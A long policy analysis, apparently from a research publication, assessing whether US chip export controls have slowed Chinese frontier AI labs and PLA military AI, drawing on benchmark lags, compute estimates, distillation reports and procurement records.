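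Private tests usually show a wider gap. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek's own results had put it level with American models that were two months old. On one mathematics competition, V4 scored 97 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100 percent. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. CAISI is not a neutral party, since it belongs to the Commerce Department, as BIS does, but it chose its tests before it saw the results.

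How Chinese and American models compare also depends on the task. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the best public American models in Arena's tests of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see), according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that in 41 tasks that involved attacking a web browser's software, the strongest American models gained full control in an average of 20, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

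Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months on Epoch AI's capabilities index, with a range of four to fourteen months. That average can't be compared directly with the 93 days because the indexes differ. In Raschka's figures, which can be compared over time, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind.

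The leading Chinese models have been trailing the frontier by fewer days. It is less clear whether they are closer in ability, because the frontier is now advancing faster. METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. If the whole American frontier had sped up by the same factor, a 93-day lag would represent about as much progress as a six-month lag used to.

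### How a shortage of chips slows a laboratory

A laboratory with too few chips can train a smaller model or take longer to train the same one. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips would need about 49 days for the main training run of a model like Kimi K3. The same number of Nvidia's GB300s could in theory finish in about five days.

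Most of a project's computing goes into work that never appears in the final model. Researchers test designs and data on small models, and most of the ideas fail. Cunningham puts the final run at a fifth or less of a project's total computing. If it were exactly a fifth, and each cluster kept the same speed throughout, the whole project would occupy the Huawei cluster for about eight months and the Nvidia cluster for less than one month. The laboratory with the slower cluster could therefore test far fewer ideas in the same time.

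The third use of chips is serving customers, which competes with research for the same machines. Cunningham estimates that outside customers send and receive 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day through DeepSeek's paid services. A fleet of 16,000 Ascend chips could realistically handle 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day if it ran only the large V4 Pro model, or 11 to 17 trillion if it mostly ran the smaller V4 Flash. A company with that demand and a fleet of that size has good reason to steer users towards the smaller model.

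None of this means that a laboratory with a tenth of the chips makes a tenth of the progress. Better methods steadily reduce the computing needed for a given result. If every laboratory has the same methods, a rough formula for the delay is:

Delay in years = log(computing advantage) ÷ log(yearly gain in efficiency)

If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a laboratory with a third of its competitor's computing power would reach each result about seven months later, and one with a tenth would be about 15 months behind. The formula is crude, but it explains why a large shortage of chips can produce a modest and fairly steady lag. If the controls were working, one would therefore expect a steady lag of several months, but the same lag might appear if Chinese companies were simply good at following their competitors.

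### What the laboratories say

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but bans on advanced chips were. His account is useful because critics of the controls cite DeepSeek most often.

Liang was more specific in July 2026, according to a leaked transcript of a private meeting with investors. Cunningham writes that Liang reportedly said DeepSeek had an allocation of roughly 16,000 Huawei accelerators, equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips. Cunningham finds that four-to-one ratio reasonable for running models. For training large models, the estimated ratio is eight or ten to one, so the allocation would equal only 1,600 to 2,000 GB300s. The transcript is secondhand, and a founder raising money may want to sound well supplied.

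The most direct recent evidence is in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Unnamed sources said that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. BIS's control on large rentals had taken effect a week earlier.

If each new Moonshot model arrived 64 days behind the frontier, as K3.1 Pro did, and Moonshot released one every six months, its lag would reach about eight months just before each new release. With a year between releases, the lag would reach about fourteen months. China's overall lag would grow less, because other Chinese companies would release models in between.

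But this forecast comes from anonymous sources and concerns a complete loss of access, whereas the new rule allows rentals below its threshold and case-by-case licences above it. The forecast is more useful as evidence about the past. If Moonshot would need twice as long without rented Nvidia chips, those rentals had been softening the effect of the controls for as long as Moonshot relied on them.

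Z.AI, another leading Chinese developer, has already missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5. One source blamed the delay partly on American companies' better defences against copying, and said the new limits on computing could push the launch into 2027. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the same two pressures.

### Which chips trained the Chinese models

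DeepSeek's V3 and R1 shook investors' confidence in American AI in early 2025, and many people concluded that the controls had failed. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) notes that both models relied on Nvidia's H800. The October 2022 rule had allowed sales of this chip, a near-copy of the H100. V3 and R1 are therefore good evidence that the first rule set its limit in the wrong place, but they are weak evidence of what DeepSeek could have done with H20s or Huawei chips alone.

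| Model | Released or announced | What is known about the training chips |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | Nvidia H800 |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | Nvidia H800 |
| DeepSeek V4 (preview) | April 2026 | Huawei Ascend for some of the training, according to Reuters; main run unclear |
| LongCat 2.0, from the delivery company Meituan | By June 2026 | More than 50,000 Chinese accelerators, probably similar to the Ascend 910B |
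| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Undisclosed; Moonshot appears to keep Nvidia chips for its most important runs |

It is unclear how much of V4's training DeepSeek did on Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek said it had optimised the model for these chips, which many readers took to mean that it had trained the model on them. Cunningham found no proof that V4's pre-training, the main and most demanding stage, took place on Huawei hardware. Ascend chips handle the later work much better, much of which consists of running the model repeatedly and grading its answers. Cunningham concludes that a 16,000-chip Huawei fleet could plausibly do much of this later work.

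Meituan's LongCat 2.0 is the best example of a large model trained without Nvidia chips. From Meituan's description, Cunningham estimates that the final run would have taken about 33 days, and judges the account technically feasible. Outside tests place the model near Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, well below the leading systems. Some of that gap may reflect Meituan's inexperience compared with DeepSeek or Moonshot, rather than its chips. Still, the strongest Chinese developers apparently prefer Nvidia chips for their most important work, even though their government wants them to buy Chinese ones.

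### Did scarcity make Chinese companies more efficient?

Critics of the controls argue that a shortage of chips forced Chinese engineers to find methods that need less computation, and that these methods made up for the missing chips. Such methods do exist. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion for each token, which cuts the arithmetic by more than 95 percent compared with using them all. Cunningham estimates that its pre-training took about 2.4 × 10^25 operations, assuming that Moonshot used as much text as Meituan did.

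The savings also reach customers. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest comparable American model on five of seven CAISI tests, with results ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive.

But American companies want to save money too, and they can read the papers that Chinese laboratories publish. A method that doubles what each chip can do also helps a company with ten times as many chips. 祁 observes that some OpenAI and Google models now compete on cost as well as ability, which threatens their Chinese competitors' selling point. Scarcity can shorten the delay, especially if it leads engineers to try methods that nobody else is trying. It would cancel the delay only if Chinese laboratories kept finding large savings that their competitors could not copy.

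Kimi K3's pre-training used an estimated 2.5 × 10^25 operations, about a quarter of the level at which a 2023 American executive order required developers to report a training run. The size of the final run may therefore not be Moonshot's main constraint. A shortage of chips may do more damage earlier, when researchers are looking for better methods, because it limits how many ideas they can try. How much this hurts China depends on how quickly discoveries spread. Published methods reach Beijing within days, but American companies now publish few of their best methods.

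### Learning from American models

Chinese laboratories can also save computing through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. In modern training, a model attempts a task many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. If one attempt in fifty works, the laboratory has to run forty-nine failed attempts to get one useful example. A stronger model may solve the task on the first or second try and leave a record of every step, so using its answers can save most of that computing.

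In February 2026 Anthropic said it had traced more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 accounts, to people connected with the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It reported a larger campaign in September. These are Anthropic's own findings about its competitors, and 祁 notes that the Chinese companies have not publicly confirmed all the details.

The numbers don't show how much the copying helped. If each exchange averaged 5,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would total 80 billion tokens, or about 0.2 percent of the text Meituan used for LongCat. But a small amount of excellent material can matter a great deal in the later stages of training, when laboratories teach a model to reason and use tools.

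Distillation might also explain why Chinese models are so uneven. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests it as a reason for Kimi K3's poor results in cyberattacks. American companies try to stop their public models from helping with such attacks, so a developer copying those models' outputs would find fewer good examples of cyberattacks than of ordinary programming. But Moonshot could also have produced this pattern by choosing to spend its limited computing on work that customers pay for.

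Distillation substitutes for chips, which matters when judging the controls. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what Chinese developers can do with their own computing, people and data from what they get from the United States, including smuggled chips and distilled answers. A three-month lag reflects both. If distillation contributes a lot, the controls could be greatly reducing Chinese laboratories' own capacity while the published gap stays small.

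American companies' defences against distillation can do what chip rules cannot, because a customer can copy a model's answers without owning a GPU. The crackdown on distillation and the new limits on rented computing began at almost the same time, so if Chinese models fall behind in 2027, it will be difficult to say which was responsible.

### Openness and the 2026 ecosystem study

Most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights. This makes commercial sense for a company short of chips, because customers can run the model on their own machines. DW (2026) links the chip restrictions to Chinese companies' preference for open models with "good enough" technology. This link is plausible, and Jin and colleagues have tried to test a similar one.

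They counted how often developers made their own copies of projects, or "forked" them, on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, in the weeks around four American policy events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022, the chip controls of October 2022 and October 2023, and the new controls of December 2024. They compared large language model projects with other projects, and compared activity they attributed to China with activity they attributed to the United States.

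After the events, weekly forks per language-model project rose by 0.143 in the Chinese group and by 0.012 in the American group, a difference of about one fork per project every eight weeks. The study also found more Chinese research on efficient computing after October 2022.

The design has a serious weakness because the researchers did not know each developer's country and inferred it from the time of day. They assigned activity between midnight and about 6 p.m. to China and the rest to the United States. GitHub's public records use Universal Time, in which those hours include the whole European working day and the morning in New York. A rise in interest during the working day in Berlin would therefore be counted as Chinese.

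DeepSeek released V3 less than four weeks after the controls of December 2024, which gave Chinese developers an obvious reason, unrelated to American policy, to copy language-model projects. The comparison with other kinds of project removes general trends on GitHub, but not news that affected only language models. Also, the CHIPS Act is mainly a subsidy for American factories and research.

The research counts also need careful interpretation. The study measures the difference between the numbers of Chinese and American papers on efficiency, not the share of each country's papers on that topic, so the measure would rise if Chinese researchers wrote more papers on every subject.

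Jin and colleagues mostly describe their results as associations, and the evidence supports no more than that. The results are consistent with the controls having pushed Chinese developers towards open models, but do not establish it. They also provide almost no evidence on whether Chinese models would have been better or worse without the controls. Jin and colleagues note that both governments were encouraging open-source AI before the chip controls began.

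### Good models and smaller businesses

Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, which suggests a much wider commercial gap than any test score does. Z.AI earned $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI's assessment of its GLM-5.2 model, although its revenue had doubled every year since 2022.

A shortage of chips could explain part of this revenue gap. A company without enough chips can't serve more paying users, and a model that is a few months behind may lose the customers who pay the most. But Chinese companies also charge less, and when they publish a model's weights, other businesses can run it without paying them. Customers abroad may also avoid Chinese services for security or political reasons. Nobody has separated the effects of these causes, so the revenue figures are better evidence that a commercial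 gap exists than of what caused it.

Investment figures also support arguments on both sides about whether the controls have slowed Chinese AI. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives private AI investment of $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. Supporters of the controls could say that investors avoid companies that cannot buy chips. Critics could say that Chinese laboratories came within a few months of their American competitors on a small fraction of the money, so the controls clearly did not stop them. The figures leave out state funding and much of what large companies such as Alibaba spend from their own profits.

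Critics also question whether the race to build the best single model is the one that matters. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American developers with dozens of strong Chinese ones. In written testimony to the House Select Committee on China, Kyle Chan said that Chinese policymakers care more about using AI in factories, hospitals and government services than about building artificial general intelligence. A six-month-old model may be good enough to inspect car parts. For that goal, the controls would matter mainly by affecting the cost and supply of chips for running models, and a ranking of frontier models would not measure the damage.

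### What a before-and-after comparison cannot show

The effect of the controls is hard to judge by comparing Chinese AI before and after October 2022, because almost the entire commercial history of chatbots has taken place since then. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the first chip controls, so there was no earlier period in which Chinese companies competed in this market with free access to chips.

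The rules also changed repeatedly, and Chinese companies found ways around each version. They bought H800s while they could, then H20s, and they rented or smuggled better chips throughout. So the record is mostly evidence about leaky controls, not about what strict ones would have done. Over the same period, American companies raised far more money, the Chinese government introduced its own rules for chatbots, and thousands of engineers in both countries became more skilled.

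This undermines confident claims that the controls have worked or that they have failed. The United States also had more capital and a head start, which could explain a persistent American lead. Moonshot might have built a better model than Kimi K3 if it could have bought as many Nvidia chips as it could afford, so the controls may have slowed it despite K3's success.

Chinese developers pay high prices for restricted chips, rent them abroad and save them for their most important training runs, which would make little sense if they had all the computing power they needed. Together with the estimated shortage of computing power inside China, this makes it likely that the controls have delayed the leading Chinese laboratories by some months. A delay of several years seems unlikely given how close their models have come. The test scores and release dates cannot narrow the estimate much further.

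The new limits on rentals may provide a better test. If the controls slow AI development, laboratories that depend heavily on overseas Nvidia chips should slow down more than those with large supplies of their own. Both groups face the same crackdown on distillation, so it should not explain a difference between them. If Moonshot's releases slip to once a year while those of better-supplied competitors do not, that will be stronger evidence than any so far that the controls are having an effect.

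## Have the controls slowed military AI?

The controls have made it slower and more awkward for the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, to buy American AI chips. PLA units and the universities that work with them have kept trying to buy them, and some of the universities have succeeded. Nobody outside the Chinese military can tell whether the controls have delayed any weapon or command system.

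Most of the public evidence comes from procurement records, which Chinese public bodies publish to invite bids and announce winners. Award notices name the winner and often the price, but few records show whether the chips were delivered. A laboratory that requested sixteen H100s may have received all sixteen, four older chips or nothing.

### What the military has asked for

The largest study is *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) by WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses. It describes more than 3,800 Chinese military and government records from 2019 to 2025. More than 540 of them name a specific accelerator, and WireScreen traced 374 companies behind the transactions. The buyers come from every major branch of the PLA. The biggest buyer is the Cyberspace Force, which handles cyberwarfare and reconnaissance, according to The New York Times'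 *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026).

John Costello, who wrote the WireScreen report, told the newspaper that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military. His claim is stronger than the records support, because they include awards, in which suppliers agreed to provide the chips, but no final deliveries. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* makes the same point. Still, it would be surprising if suppliers had filled none of these contracts over six years.

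*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covers only requests. The researchers used keyword searches and a language model to find more than 9,000 AI-related PLA requests from 2023 and 2024, then read a large subset themselves. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once, but none was for a major weapons system. Most requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments and prototypes.

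That report largely left out requests for chips. Two of its authors, McFaul and Bresnick, covered them in April 2026 in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, which describes hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025, for example, a PLA laboratory wanted sixteen H100s to model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics with the help of Chinese language models. McFaul and Bresnick say they cannot assess how many American chips the PLA actually uses.

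### Universities that work with the military

Evidence of completed purchases is stronger for universities, especially the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group with close ties to the arms industry. All seven are on the Entity List, and CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* names them among the top winners of PLA contracts for AI goods and services.

Reuters (2024) found that ten Chinese entities had obtained restricted Nvidia chips inside servers in roughly the three months after BIS tightened its rules in November 2023. In March 2026, Baptista, also of Reuters, reported that four universities had bought Supermicro servers with restricted chips over the previous year. Harbin Institute of Technology, which bought a system with eight A100s, and Beihang University, which bought a workstation with four, are both among the Seven Sons.

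In June, Bloomberg identified seven universities with military or defence-industry ties that were seeking H200s, and more than 25 universities and laboratories that had or wanted older Nvidia chips. It could not tell whether any of the seven had obtained H200s. According to Baptista (2026), in *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, records published since then show that one of the seven, Northwestern Polytechnical University, bought two H200s in October. Its cybersecurity school had also signed contracts in January to rent servers with eight H200s each.

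The two purchased chips went to Beihang's management school. Defence-linked universities do not always buy chips for weapons projects, and a Beihang graduate told The Wire China that military work was a small part of what the university did. But outsiders cannot see whether chips stay in the department that ordered them.

The table shows the latest stage of a purchase that each source documents. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), one of the sources in the table, counted at least 56 restricted chips, worth about $1.7 million, in contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026.

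| Source | Buyers | Requests | Awards or purchases | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireScreen | PLA units, academies and listed institutes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Probasco and colleagues | PLA | Yes | No | No |
| McFaul and Bresnick | PLA | Yes | No | No |
| Bloomberg | Defence-linked universities and laboratories | Yes | Unclear for H200s | Some institutions say they use older chips |
| Baptista | Northwestern Polytechnical and other universities | Yes | Yes | Not directly |
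| C4ADS | Universities and research institutes | Yes | Yes | No |

Some of the best evidence that chips arrived comes from outside the procurement system, because researchers like to publicize their equipment. Reuters' *How Chinese entities are already using Nvidia’s powerful H200 AI chips* cites two examples, neither of them military: a Beijing professor who says his laboratory owns eight H200s, and a paper whose authors trained a model on four. Reuters published this in December 2025, months before the first licensed H200s reached China.

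### What changed after October 2022

Before the chip controls, the PLA could buy American AI chips with little legal difficulty. CSET's earlier study *Silicon Twist* concluded that probably none of the AI chips it found in sales to PLA units and defence companies had needed an export licence. The rule on military buyers did not cover foreign-made chips shipped from outside the United States, and none of the seven suppliers CSET identified was on an end-user list. Military buyers therefore faced their first serious obstacle when the United States restricted chip exports to all of China by technical specification, including exports of chips made in Taiwan.

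The closest thing to a measured effect comes from the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, a Cyberspace Force research institute on the Entity List since 2019. Costello told The New York Times that the institute seemed to have more trouble getting chips after the 2022 and 2023 controls. Some of its bids for American technology failed, and it had to relist them in another form. He said military buyers in general lowered some technical requirements, found new suppliers and took about a year to adapt.

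A year's disruption is plausible, but the estimate rests on one analyst's reading of a set of records. Tenders also fail for ordinary reasons, such as too few bidders. To measure the effect properly, researchers would need to compare failure rates before and after each rule, preferably alongside the rates for goods the rules did not restrict.

The chip models named in WireScreen's records suggest that demand persisted. The A100 appears in 177 records and the H100 in 58. The H100 records are stronger evidence because the United States restricted that chip before it went on general sale. Nearly all 58 must therefore reflect attempts to get a chip that sellers could not legally export to China without a licence. The A800 appears in 70 records from the year or so when it was legal to sell in China, so military buyers evidently took up the permitted version quickly. These counts don't show how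 many chips were involved, because one record may cover a single chip or a hundred.

Suppliers changed more visibly. Some of the newer ones had a single employee and existed only to bid for one listed buyer. Some companies switched from food trading to GPU distribution on the day they changed their names. Buyers also asked for servers from approved Chinese brands with Nvidia chips inside, so that the purchase would look domestic.

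Better-known companies took part too. The Wire China reports that Sitonholy, a company in Tianjin, was an Nvidia "elite partner" when it won a 780,000-yuan contract in 2022 to supply accelerators to a Cyberspace Force unit. The Commerce Department sanctioned it in 2024, long after any chips would have been delivered.

Prices are harder to interpret because no source follows what the military paid for the same chip over time. The university records show why renting is attractive, though. Northwestern Polytechnical paid 874,700 yuan (about $123,000) for its two H200s. Its two rental contracts cost 882,700 yuan in total and, if each covered one full server, gave it sixteen H200s for seven months. That is around 11 yuan, or $1.60, per chip per hour if the servers were available all day. A commercial customer in the United States would not consider that expensive, so being on the Entity List since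 2001 does not seem to have raised the university's rental price much.

The PLA also rents computing power. Its Joint Logistics Support Force awarded a 20 million yuan framework contract to Paratera, a Chinese computing company. If the chips are already in a Chinese data centre, the PLA can start using them without any shipment crossing a border.

### Why small orders are hard to stop

Many of these orders are tiny by the standards of commercial AI. A single server with eight chips cannot train a leading model, but Michael Deng of Bloomberg Economics told Bloomberg that it is enough to adapt an open Chinese model for cyber operations or autonomous weapons.

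The memory requirements support this. At 8 bits per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model fits on one H100. Even Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and would need about 1,400 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, would fit on two servers with eight H200s each. Fine-tuning a model takes more memory than running it, but methods that adjust only a small part of the model keep the requirement manageable.

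Suppose a typical military project needs sixteen H100s. If enforcement had stopped 99 percent of the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's median estimate, the remaining 6,600 would have been enough for more than 400 such projects. Competition from commercial buyers would have raised the price, but the army could probably have paid it. Shenzhen University bought three H100s in September 2026 for about 257,000 yuan each. At that price, sixteen would cost around 4.1 million yuan, or $600,000.

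Only near-total denial would stop projects of this size. End-user lists and end-use checks are least effective here, because the exporter may be several resales away from the laboratory and a single server raises few suspicions. BIS's new rule on data centres would not help either, because sixteen H200s have about 2 percent of the computing power at which it begins to apply.

Slower hardware is even harder to control. In June 2026, the National Supercomputing Center in Jinan, which is on the Entity List, awarded a contract worth about $22,000 for Nvidia RTX 5090 graphics cards and DGX Spark desktop computers, according to Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026). The listing should block both products if they are under US jurisdiction. But The Wire China notes that Chinese companies can legally sell some foreign-made Nvidia products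 below the technical thresholds to listed universities.

Some military projects are large. The National University of Defense Technology, on the Entity List since 2015, awarded a contract worth 396 million yuan (about $55 million) for a cluster of 474 servers, the largest in WireScreen's data. An order of that size needs a substantial supplier, a building and a lot of power, and investigators can look for all three.

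The table gives a rough guide to which controls could limit which kind of project.

| Military project | Computing needed | What could limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects in a drone's video | Often no advanced chip | Very little |
| Running or adapting an open model | One to a few servers | Near-total denial of chips |
| Simulating airflow or structures (one university institute rented at least 24 A100s) | Tens of chips, or far more for the hardest problems | Near-total denial; checks on large orders |
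| Training a leading language model | Tens of thousands of chips | Limits on China's total supply |

Opponents of licensing H200 sales can argue that a bigger legal supply means more leaks. If one in a thousand of the roughly 100,000 licensed H200s ended up with military users, that would be 100 chips, nearly twice the number C4ADS found in six and a half months of contracts. Supporters can answer that a laboratory wanting eight chips could already get them on the grey market, so licensed sales would change little. For small projects, the supporters have the better argument. The military case against large licensed sales depends much more on what Chinese companies would train with the chips than on leaks.

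### The route through commercial models

The PLA can benefit from American chips without owning any by using models that Chinese companies trained on them. McFaul and Bresnick found PLA requests for systems built on models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek. One unit wanted DeepSeek for translation, document writing and analysing flight paths. Others wanted it to command groups of unmanned vehicles or to support "psychological attack".

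End-use rules can do almost nothing about this, because developers have already used the chips by the time a military user appears. The only chip rules that help are those that limit the total computing power available to Chinese developers.

How much the controls help depends on how quickly China's army adopts new models and how much it needs the latest ones. The army seems to adopt them quickly. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and in March a military unit in Anhui Province published a request for a cyber training system that had to work with DeepSeek and perform "intelligent attack". So if the controls delay China's best commercial models by some months, they probably delay the army's access to them by a similar amount.

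A delay hardly matters for translating documents, because a model from last spring will do. It probably matters most for offensive cyber operations, where small differences in ability can decide whether an attack works. In the British and American tests in July, Kimi K3 was far behind the strongest American models at this kind of work.

Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, accepts that some military uses of AI, particularly computer vision, do not require advanced chips, and that stricter controls would not cripple Chinese military AI in every area. He treats the controls as "a delaying tactic" that gives the US military time to prepare. This is easier to defend than the claim that they prevent the PLA from obtaining AI.

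Chip controls also cannot keep militaries from obtaining AI models that anyone can download. The PLA laboratory that requested sixteen H100s wanted to use a model it called DeepSeek-70B. This was probably the version that DeepSeek built on Llama, which the American company Meta had released for anyone to download.

### Does the Chinese military rely on Nvidia?

Nvidia denies that the PLA depends on American chips. Jensen Huang, the company's chief executive, has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on them because of security concerns. A company spokesperson called the idea that the PLA depends on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs" silly, and said China had enough domestic chips for all its military applications, "with millions to spare".

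The company has a point about scale. An army that wants a few thousand chips can presumably get them from Huawei ahead of other customers. The Jamestown Foundation, an American policy group, reported that PLA tenders were shifting towards Huawei's chips. Reuters found demand for those chips among PLA affiliates but could not confirm the shift. If the shift is real, Chinese policy may explain it just as well as American controls do, since the government wants its military to buy domestic technology.

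The claim of "millions to spare" is harder to believe when Huawei is short of memory and raising its prices. The requests are also awkward for Nvidia, because units that had all the suitable domestic chips they wanted would have little reason to specify A100s by name, deal with shell companies and risk a failed tender. The units making these requests may have software written for Nvidia's tools, or they may want the faster chip. The New York Times suggests that some buyers may have wanted to take the chips apart and look for weaknesses.

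Much of the argument depends on what "rely" means. The PLA could probably run most of its AI projects without Nvidia, though the work would be slower and some software would have to be rewritten. It also clearly wants Nvidia's chips. If both are true, denying it the chips has a real but limited effect, and the small numbers in public records do not prove that the chips are harmless.

A congressional commission makes a stronger claim for the controls, finding that China's gap in computing power is "largely due to U.S. export controls on advanced chips" (quoted in Stan 2026, *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips*). That finding is about the whole country rather than its military. A national shortage probably affects the military somewhat, but an army with priority access may be the last customer affected.

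### What public records leave out

The most sensitive purchases are probably secret, so the published ones may be a poor sample. Some published records hide the buyer's name. CSET's requests are no longer online, so others would struggle to check them. Probasco and colleagues have no information on how well the resulting systems performed.

Changes in the number of records over time are also hard to interpret. The controls gave buyers a reason to hide American chips inside larger orders or behind domestic brands, so a fall could mean fewer purchases or better concealment. A rise could simply reflect the boom in AI since 2022.

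American officials may know more, since the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) put some of the material for a joint report on Chinese AI models in a classified annex. In the public evidence, the most directly supported delay is the year or so that Costello thinks military buyers needed to find new suppliers. This is a delay in buying chips, and the army may have made up some of it by renting chips or using older ones in the meantime.
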